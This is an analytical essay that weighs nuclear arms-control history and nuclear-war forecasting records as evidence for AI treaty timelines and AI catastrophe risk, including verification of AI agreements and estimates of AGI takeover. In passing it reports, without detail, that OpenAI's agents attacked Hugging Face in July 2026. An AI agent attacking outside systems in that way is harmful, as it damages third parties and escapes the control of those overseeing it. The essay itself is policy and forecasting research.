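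The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If formal talks began in January 2027 and took only as long as those for New START, the United States and Russia would have gone 22 months without a binding limit on their long-range nuclear forces by the time the talks ended.

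### Why agreement took so long

A country that is behind in nuclear weapons has little reason to accept a freeze. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, and the Baruch Plan would have stopped it from building one while the Americans still had theirs. SALT I came only after the Soviets had largely caught up in long-range missiles. China now rejects three-way talks with the United States and Russia on similar grounds. It has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*.

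But unequal terms don't always prevent a deal. The NPT favours the first five nuclear powers, yet formal talks on it took less than three years. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to *40 ročný odkaz z minulosti* (Nanias, 2026).

**Verification.** The test ban talks stalled for years over inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept at most three. The two sides then set aside underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and agreed within months to ban the rest. They signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure the explosions. SALT I avoided the problem by limiting launchers, which satellites could count, instead of warheads.

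Mistrust also delayed agreements. The Soviets walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in 1985. In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a sweeping agreement in Reykjavik, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory. In 1987 the Soviets dropped that condition and signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev's leadership probably mattered a great deal, which makes the timing of such agreements hard to forecast, because nobody can reliably predict years ahead who will be in power.

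The hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis within a year. The destruction of Hiroshima was a far greater shock, but no nuclear treaty followed for 14 years. The difference may be that diplomats in 1962 already had proposals they could quickly turn into agreements, while in 1946 they were starting from nothing. The INF Treaty is a less clear example of a scare leading to a treaty, since it came four years after the war scare of 1983, under a new Soviet leader.

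Difficulty with verification seems to best explain how long arms control took, because the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly made progress once they changed the terms to something they could check. Nuclear scares probably help mainly when a workable draft already exists.

### What governments and companies agreed on AI in 2026

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They couldn't agree on what to call the subject, so the White House statement uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise say almost the same thing, and both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two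 countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its own account of the meeting, China says AI should stay under human control but mentions no military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí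 rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

The incident channel is the closest of these steps to a nuclear precedent. The two governments announced it about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, compared with eight months between the Cuban Missile Crisis and the hotline. But announcing a channel is a smaller step than signing an agreement on how it will work, and neither government's statement connects the channel to the attack. A quick agreement to communicate is also weak evidence that limits are coming. After the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union took another nine years to limit their missiles, and the same interval would put the first US–China limits on AI in 2035.

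In September six American companies signed a separate White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

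Informal nuclear commitments are a better guide to voluntary AI commitments than treaty negotiating times are. Governments sometimes made these informal commitments very quickly. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. But informal commitments can end suddenly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviets resumed less than three years later. These cases suggest that voluntary AI commitments will come sooner than binding ones and be easier to abandon.

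### Which event starts the AI clock

Each row of the table pairs an event in AI with a nuclear interval it might match.

| Event in AI | Interval applied | Date of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Hiroshima to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 18 years | 2040 |
| Open letter calling for a pause in training, March 2023 | Guest's forecast, 4 years after widespread alarm (2 to 8) | 2027 (2025 to 2031) |
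| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cuban Missile Crisis to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 10 months | May 2027 |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Guest's average for talks between Washington and Moscow, 3.4 years | Early 2030 |

None of these AI events is a good match for its nuclear counterpart. ChatGPT's release alarmed some people but did not destroy a city. The attack on Hugging Face did not bring two governments to the edge of war, and there is no nearly finished AI treaty that it could speed up. The US–China dialogue is for exchanging views, and neither government has said that it is negotiating limits on what companies may build, so negotiating time, as defined here, has not begun.

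The four years in Guest's forecast probably haven't started either. In 2023 he thought that leaders in the United States and China were not yet alarmed enough for the agreement he had in mind. Concern has grown since then, and VOA quotes a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". While the American president holds that view, drastic joint measures are not politically possible in Guest's sense. The years since 2023 therefore don't test his forecast, though they do show that the leaders who would have to sign an agreement can take a long time to become alarmed.

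The obstacles that slowed nuclear treaties mostly apply to AI too. Unequal supplies of chips could hinder an AI agreement as unequal arsenals hindered nuclear ones. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making chips, and the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to them three days before the summit. If an agreement capped each country's computing power at its present level, China would have much the same reason to reject it as it has to reject limits on warheads.

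### Whether anyone could verify an AI agreement

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how countries checked compliance with nuclear agreements and whether similar methods could work for AI development that requires thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking such development need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors solved.

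He calls for substantial preparation. Engineers would need affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing company or government secrets. Countries would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, with powers they could quickly extend once they wanted a full agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of checks that could back one another up. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If the layers are largely independent, a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

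These methods are better suited to checking limits on training large models than to checking most other AI rules. A large data centre is hard to hide because it is big and uses a lot of power, much as a missile silo was hard to hide from satellites in 1972. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, just as they couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so inspectors or monitoring devices would have to check that. These methods would also miss a developer who needed only a few chips, which better algorithms may make possible.

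The agreement that Bessent described would be much harder to check. It is the first limit on AI that the two presidents have reportedly accepted, and it is among the hardest to verify. An inspector at a command centre could watch an officer approve a target, but could not tell whether the officer would judge targets independently in a war or simply accept whatever the software recommended. The military could also change the software after the inspector left. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

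Guest assumed that negotiators would have time to settle the details of verification during the talks. This could be optimistic, since the treaty on underground tests was held up for 16 years by the lack of an agreed way to measure explosions. If engineers begin serious work on the monitoring devices only once governments want a treaty, the four years he assumed could be too short.

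## How forecasts of nuclear events have fared

If nuclear history is a poor guide to nuclear events, there is little reason to use it to forecast AI. Some nuclear forecasts are now old enough to check. Forecasters badly overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons but were fairly good at predicting which ones. There is very little evidence on whether their forecasts of nuclear war were accurate.

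Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

### Three forecasts that have come due

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech, Snow claimed to know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that some bombs would go off if enough states made enough of them. That claim has no deadline, so nobody can score it. But the version Tannenwald quotes has a ten-year deadline, and no bomb had gone off by 1970 except in tests, so it gets the worst possible score.

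Snow also thought that a dozen or more states could acquire fission and hydrogen bombs in about six years. He was roughly right about how long a project takes, since the successful ones that began before 1970 took about seven years on average. But very few of those states tried, and only China joined the nuclear powers in the next six years.

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By the end of 1975, six countries had tested a bomb and Israel probably had untested ones. But Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop proliferation failed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed within about five years. His warning may have helped to prevent the spread it described, which makes it hard to score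 fairly as a forecast.

Extending the existing trend would have given a better forecast. By March 1963, a little under 18 years after the first US test, three other countries had tested a bomb, about one every six years. At that rate two more would have done so by the end of 1975, and China and India did. With so few countries the match was partly luck, but it is some evidence for forecasting from base rates rather than from alarm.

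The third forecast is much harder to judge. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 experts on non-proliferation and national security about how likely a nuclear attack was. Their median answer was 10% within five years and 20% within ten (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). No attack came, but the median answer had implied an 80% chance of that over the decade.

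Suppose a rival forecaster had put the ten-year risk at 2%, and so the chance of a quiet decade at 98%. Lugar's experts put that chance at 80%, so the quiet decade favours the rival by only about 1.2 to 1. It would take about 15 such decades in a row to favour the rival by 20 to 1. The experts' ten-year forecast has a good Brier score, 0.04, but a forecast of zero would have scored better even if the reasoning behind it was poor.

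The longer record is a somewhat stronger test. The experts' ten-year figure is equivalent to 2.2% a year, and at that rate the chance of no attack from 1945 to 2026 would have been only about 16%. Their estimate was probably too high for an average year, although 2005 may not have been typical.

### Which countries would get the bomb

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on long-range nuclear forecasts. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

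Each survey covered 21 candidates, mostly countries with past or present weapons programmes or the means to start one. Five of the 42 forecasts concerned a country that went on to test and declare a bomb within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that they could have lowered this rate by adding unlikely countries such as Iceland and Fiji. With all 200 or so countries in both surveys, it would have been a little over 1%.

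The specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. Giving every country the overall base rate, which nobody knew in advance, would have scored about 0.08. Both groups' probabilities matched the actual frequencies about equally well. The specialists did better mainly because they could more accurately distinguish the countries that would get the bomb from those that would not.

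*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, measures how well specialists and generalists distinguished countries that got the bomb from countries that did not. When one country of each kind was compared on the 25-year questions, the specialists gave the higher probability to the country that got the bomb about 97% of the time, and the generalists did so about 89% of the time. The specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

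These results are less impressive than they look, because the five positive cases come from only three countries. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, and India, which counts once, had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The participants also had to work quickly, on a scale with steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock tested specialists in border disputes and secession in the same way on changes to national borders, and they did no better than other people.

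Still, this is evidence that people can forecast some nuclear events decades ahead. Forecasts that drew on knowledge of particular countries were more accurate than the base rate, so a forecaster who used the base rate alone would have missed most of what could be known.

Current forecasters expect the bomb to spread faster than it has so far. By November 2025, 61 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered NMorrison's question, *Will a new nuclear-armed state emerge before 2030?* (2023), and their combined forecast was 55%. Forecasters on a related question gave an 80% chance of ten or more nuclear states at some point before 2035. Together these forecasts imply a new nuclear state every five or six years, about twice the average pace since 1945. Iran probably explains much of the difference. In 2024, before the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants, the median expert in the survey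 by Williams and colleagues gave it a 25% chance of getting the bomb by 2030.

### Live estimates of nuclear war

That survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest of its kind. The 110 experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%.

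Luisa Rodriguez, in her 2019 analysis for Rethink Priorities, combined estimates from several sources instead of running a new survey. She put the chance of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. These are simple averages, and her ingredients reproduce them:

- **Any nuclear war:** the historical rate of 1.4%, a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes (0.39%), the Lugar survey (about 2.2%) and a 2018 forecast by superforecasters (0.4%).
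- **US–Russian war:** the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues (0.9%), a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts (0.24%) and the 2018 superforecasters (0.01%).

Forecasts by Lugar's experts make up half of the total used to calculate the 1.1% average, although Rodriguez noted that the period they covered had already passed without an attack. Without them, the average falls to about 0.7%. The average for US–Russian war depends even more on one source. Barrett and colleagues account for nearly four-fifths of its total, and they modelled only war started by mistake.

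The table converts these and other forecasts to annual probabilities, assuming that the risk stays constant over each period.

| Event | Forecast | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack, 2005 to 2015 | Lugar survey | 2.2% |
| Any nuclear war | Rodriguez, 2019 | 1.1% |
| Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | Tetlock's specialists, 1997 | 0.7% |
| One bomb kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 2022 tournament | Experts 0.6%, superforecasters 0.5% |
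| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a year of March 2022 | Scoblic and Samotsvety | 1.25% and 0.8% |
| US–Russian nuclear war | Rodriguez, 2019 | 0.38% |
| Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 2024 survey | Experts 0.25%, superforecasters 0.05% |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 2022 tournament | Experts 0.11%, superforecasters 0.05% |

The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest, mostly because the figures are for different events. A single bomb on a military base would count as a nuclear attack but would kill far fewer than 10 million people.

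Even so, some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. Superforecasters in 2022 gave the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, the same annual probability that superforecasters in 2024 gave to 10 million deaths. The 2024 group also put the chance of any deliberate nuclear detonation outside a test at 0.5% before 2030, or about 0.09% a year. The 2022 group had given a nuclear bomb killing over 1,000 people more than five times that annual probability. The 2022 tournament took place in the first year of the war in Ukraine, which may explain part of the difference.

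### Why experts give higher numbers

Experts and superforecasters do not seem to disagree much about deterrence. Williams and colleagues asked both groups whether deterrence is fragile or robust and whether a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers.

Experts and superforecasters disagree more about mistaken launches than about deliberate detonations. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that a country would launch nuclear weapons by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, 13 times the superforecasters' figure. For a deliberate detonation, the experts' figure was twice as high. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap widened with the size of the disaster. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear bomb killing over 1,000 people, though only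 four nuclear experts answered that question. For human extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, the experts' median was more than seven times as high. The institute suspects that the groups disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause.

Forecasters also disagreed about base rates. In 2024, those with low forecasts stressed that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, while those with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts and the collapse of arms control. Teams in the 2022 tournament argued over whether to spread the risk evenly across the years or treat the next two years as unusually dangerous, and forecasters who put more weight on Cold War near misses tended to give higher estimates.

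Experts may also be too worried. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists have a career incentive to exaggerate the importance of their subject, and people who fear nuclear war are probably more likely to study it. But neither group's record justifies ignoring the other. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that came due within six months. Tetlock's study supports trusting nuclear specialists over longer periods, but it compared them with generalists rather than superforecasters, and it covered the spread of nuclear weapons rather than their use.

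### Fifteen times apart over London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety published an estimate of the risk that a nuclear explosion would kill someone in London in the next month. The estimate combined the views of eight forecasters, five of them members of the group. Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert who had worked on Senate approval of New START, then estimated the probability of each step in the calculation himself.

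| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a bomb hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not got out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of those still there who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic and Samotsvety nearly agreed about the chance that a nuclear war would start. Scoblic estimated a 5% chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Their disagreement about whether people would leave in time was partly a misunderstanding. Scoblic had assumed that people would try to leave after the first nuclear exchange, but Samotsvety was thinking of readers who would leave at earlier signs of danger.

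The disagreement about London itself was more serious, because it concerned whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it starts. Samotsvety argued that someone who knew nothing could divide the possibilities into four (a single accident, a war confined to Ukraine, one confined to Europe, and one that spread further) and give each 25%. Samotsvety then lowered the last figure to account for the fear of losing both London and Moscow. Scoblic replied that dividing the possibilities differently, for example by counting several kinds of limited war within Ukraine, would give a different answer. This is the reference class problem again. His objection is right, though it applies equally to starting at 50%.

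He also denied that nuclear war between armed states has a usable base rate, since it has never happened. He called this Knightian uncertainty, meaning a risk that can't be measured from past experience. Samotsvety answered that Laplace's rule supplies a starting point even for events without precedent. The rule does supply one, but forecasters can't use it to determine whether a limited nuclear war would spread.

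The method of averaging mattered almost as much as these arguments. Samotsvety objected that Rodriguez should have used a geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root. Doing so cuts her figure for US–Russian war from 0.38% to 0.13%, and Scoblic accepted that it would lower his own estimate somewhat. But a single very low estimate can sharply reduce a geometric mean. Samotsvety's published risk estimate, 24 in a million, leaves out the highest and lowest of the eight forecasts, and including them lowers it to 3.1 in a million.

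Later events could not settle the dispute. NATO and Russia did not use nuclear weapons against each other in the following year, but that outcome was less than half a percent more likely under the 0.8% estimate than under the 1.25% estimate.

### Whether anyone can calibrate these forecasts

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. They learn calibration from feedback, and Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that nuclear use is too rare to provide it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent nuclear events a 1% chance. The probability that none of them happens is 37% if the true chance of each is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. So even if none happened, it would be unclear whether the forecaster was ten times too pessimistic.

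Carnegie researchers tested how much knowledgeable people agree about the same crisis. In 2024 they held three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with a total of 36 experts, including skilled forecasters. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They privately estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each stage to the next. The stages began with 100 more deaths and ended with an attack on an American state, with a nuclear alert and nuclear use in the region in between.

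The researchers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in the estimates. They attribute it mainly to disagreement about how wars escalate rather than to faults in forecasting as a method. For example, participants disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after 100 more people had died. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends that forecasters publish their uncertainty along with their estimates, and considers the exercise useful for learning why experts disagree.

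To get some feedback sooner, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers, because earlier research suggests that forecasts obtained this way can be as accurate as those rewarded for matching real outcomes. The researchers also included questions that resolve in 2026 and 2030, on subjects such as border clashes and new nuclear states. The outcomes will show who is good at forecasting the events that might lead to a nuclear war, but not who is right about how often such events lead to one.

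## How much weight the nuclear figures deserve in an AI forecast

The 81 years without nuclear use may amount to nearly 81 pieces of evidence for predicting nuclear war, but for predicting AI they are closer to one, because they all come from the same technology. If nuclear weapons are unusually easy to leave unused, perhaps because they have few other purposes, that affected all 81 years and would affect future years too.

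The nuclear figures are also not independent of one another. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union influenced how soon a second country built the bomb, how many armed bombers were in the air, how often false alarms were dangerous and how long treaties took. If physicists had discovered fission in a calmer decade, most of these figures would probably be different. Five nuclear figures that seem to support the same conclusion about AI are therefore much weaker evidence than five such figures from five different technologies.

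People also remember the bomb because it was extreme. Few AI forecasts start from the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis, although that research cost about five times as much as the Manhattan Project. Choosing a case for its dramatic outcome makes such outcomes look more typical than they are.

### Borrowing at a discount

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when they want to use an old trial to help interpret a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a method called the power prior. The researcher chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the old data to that power:

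new starting belief ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^w × original starting belief

An old observation counts as much as a new one if its weight, w, is 1, and is ignored if w is 0. For a record of years with and without some event, applying the weight means multiplying the number of each by w.

One example uses two trials of the AIDS drug AZT, an earlier one with 823 patients and a later one with 183. When the earlier trial's data had an average weight of 0.02, the combined data could not show whether the drug worked. When the average weight was 0.53, the 95% interval for the drug's effect just excluded zero. These trials tested the same drug and measured the same outcome, so they had far more in common than nuclear weapons and AI do.

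For 81 years without nuclear use, the Jeffreys prior gives an annual probability of

0.5 / (1 + 81w)

The table uses this as an estimate of the annual chance of an AI catastrophe. The fourth column adds AI's own four years without a catastrophe, at full weight. The last column does the same for a forecaster whose starting estimate is 1% a year, held as firmly as if it came from 50 years of data.

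| Weight | Nuclear years borrowed | Nuclear record alone | With AI's four years | With AI's four years, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.5 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 5.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 28% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.9% |

Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 raises the estimate from the nuclear record alone about ninefold, even though there is no new evidence that AI is dangerous. The estimate rises because the discount removes quiet years and so gives the Jeffreys prior more influence. That prior averages 50% a year, which few people would defend as a considered view of AI. At full weight, the two starting beliefs lead to similar estimates of 0.6% and 0.4%. At a weight of 0.1, they lead to 3.8% and 0.8%, so the discounted record has too little data to bring people who began with different views close to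 agreement.

### What the right weight depends on

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* names the difficulty of choosing the weight as the main criticism of the power prior. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, worked out what the weight should be if the old and new cases both come from a wider family whose members differ. For normally distributed measurements, it is

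w = 1 / (1 + 2nτ²/σ²)

where n is the number of old observations, τ² is the variance between members of the family, and σ² is the variance between observations of a single member.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ² is 20 times τ². A record of 81 years then gets a weight of 0.11 and is worth about 9 years of direct evidence, while a record of 810 years gets a weight of 0.012 and is worth about 10 years. Ten times as much nuclear history would add only about one year's worth of information about AI, because it would still be the history of one technology. To know τ², a forecaster would have to compare many technologies. Chen and Ibrahim warn that the old data usually contain little information about the right weight.

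Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight from how far the two cases differ. For a single unknown probability, the formula is

w = 1 / (1 + 2nD)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the new probability would predict the old data. If the nuclear risk is 0.6% a year and the AI risk is 1.2%, the weight for 81 years is 0.77. If the AI risk is 6%, the weight falls to 0.13. The formula is an approximation that works best with plenty of data, so these weights are rough.

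A forecaster can calculate the weight only if they know the AI risk, in which case they would not need the nuclear record. Reznik points out that a rough guess at the difference is good enough, because using twice the best weight does little harm. But forecasters disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of two. The formula is more useful as a check on consistency, since someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as nuclear weapons should not give the nuclear record full weight.

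### Weights chosen by judgment

People choose the weights by judgment. Freitas-Groff did so openly in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which estimates the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within 50 years of its arrival. He gathered dozens of figures and grouped them into classes.

| Reference class | Average chance of extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Animal species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 6.7% |
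| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Deaths linked to AI systems so far, extrapolated | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

He gave estimates equal weight by default, but reduced the weight of those that largely repeated one another and occasionally adjusted others when he found the intuitive case strong enough. He gave the most weight to the class of animal species, followed by the other extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

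His weighted average was 3.75%. Weighting the five classes equally would give a similar 2.6%, but using only one class could give anything from 0.005% to 6.7%. The type of average also mattered, since the geometric mean of his estimates was 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the ordinary average.

Freitas-Groff made some of his largest choices before the weighting, when he decided what to count. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. He entered this as 50% for humans alone, 6% as an average over the eight species of great ape, and 0.1% as an average over 450 species of primate. For past inventions, his figures imply that he counted about 81 threatening inventions, or nine if he grouped similar ones together. None had caused extinction, so the Jeffreys prior gave 0.6% with the longer list and 5% with the shorter one. Counting nuclear weapons alone would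 give 25%.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone needs to reach a given answer. In his data, only the effect of humans on large animals supports a chance of extinction above 50%. Knowing which comparison an argument depends on is useful, but most of the estimate is still a matter of judgment.

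### Catching the leader and signing a treaty

How much a nuclear figure should count also depends on what else is available. For how soon a rival catches the leading AI developer, there are direct measurements. The American lead over China was about seven months by one estimate, and DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's o1, counting from its preview. These two gaps measure slightly different things, but both are much closer to the question than the 49 months between the first American and Soviet bombs. If the nuclear gap counts as one observation with weight w, the average is

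(7 + 4 + 49w) / (2 + w) months

There is almost no direct evidence on how soon rival states will sign a binding agreement on AI, because formal talks on limits have not begun. The closest nuclear record is the 26 years of talks between Washington and Moscow, which produced five agreements that took effect and limited their nuclear forces. The table applies the same weights to both records. For agreements, it starts from the Jeffreys prior for rates and gives the average number of years of talks per agreement.

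| Weight on the nuclear record | Time for a rival to catch up | Years of talks per agreement, middle estimate | Years of talks per agreement, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 months | None | None |
| 0.1 | 7.6 months | 3.8 | 0.9 to 51 |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 4.9 | 2.1 to 16 |
| 1 | 20 months | 5.0 | 2.6 to 11 |

The estimated time to catch up nearly quadruples as the weight on the nuclear figure rises from 0 to 1. Full weight is hard to defend because it gives an estimate of 49 months, almost three times the longer of the two AI gaps. The nuclear figure works better as an upper limit, but that adds little here because both AI gaps are already far below it.

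More AI data would make further argument about weights unnecessary. If forecasters had ten AI gaps averaging 5.5 months, a nuclear weight of 0.1 would give an estimate of 5.9 months. Reznik shows that lowering the weight as new data arrive has no advantage, because the new data already reduce the influence of the old. A small weight above zero is still reasonable for AGI, because a developer that kept it secret might lead for longer.

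The middle estimate for the treaty changes much less, because there are no AI data to move it away from the nuclear figure. The weight mainly affects how uncertain the forecast should be. At a weight of 0.1, the record counts as half an agreement in 2.6 years of talks, and the range is so wide that it excludes very little. The nuclear figures should therefore get more weight in this forecast than in the other, but only because there is so little other evidence.

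Oliver Guest's weighted average of 4.5 years for an AI agreement gives some further support. Equal weights would have given 4.6 years, and any set of weights would have given between 2.9 and 9.4 years. His result is far less sensitive to the weights than the extinction estimates are, though it is based only on talks that succeeded.

### Whether to use a number at all

These results give some support to people who draw concepts and warnings, but not numbers, from nuclear history when forecasting AI. If the weight is a guess and the starting belief largely determines the result, a calculation can make an opinion look like evidence. People also tend to repeat a number without its conditions. Freitas-Groff mentions the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people invoke the outside view to end a conversation.

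But the comparison can still shape a forecast that leaves out the number. Hatz lists proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, a government project like the Manhattan Project, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Someone who calls for an AI Manhattan Project has probably assumed that a large enough commitment brings success within a few years, even if they never give a date. The EU's AI Act borrows instead from product safety law, which may lead people to think of AI failures as defects that a company can fix with a recall.

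Freitas-Groff adds that people tend to estimate by starting from some number and adjusting it. Without a reference class, they may start from a vague sense that the event is unlikely and call it 1%. If they start from an explicit nuclear figure, other people can at least dispute it.

This is the better argument, provided forecasters publish the weight along with the result. In *The Power Prior*, Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues recommend trying several weights, including 0 and 1. For an AI treaty, any weight from 0.1 to 1 gives a middle estimate of about four or five years of talks, which is worth reporting with its range. For an AI catastrophe, combining the same nuclear record with the Jeffreys prior and AI's own four-year record gives 0.6% to 10% a year, depending on the weight. A forecaster with a range that wide should publish all of it or leave the nuclear figure out.
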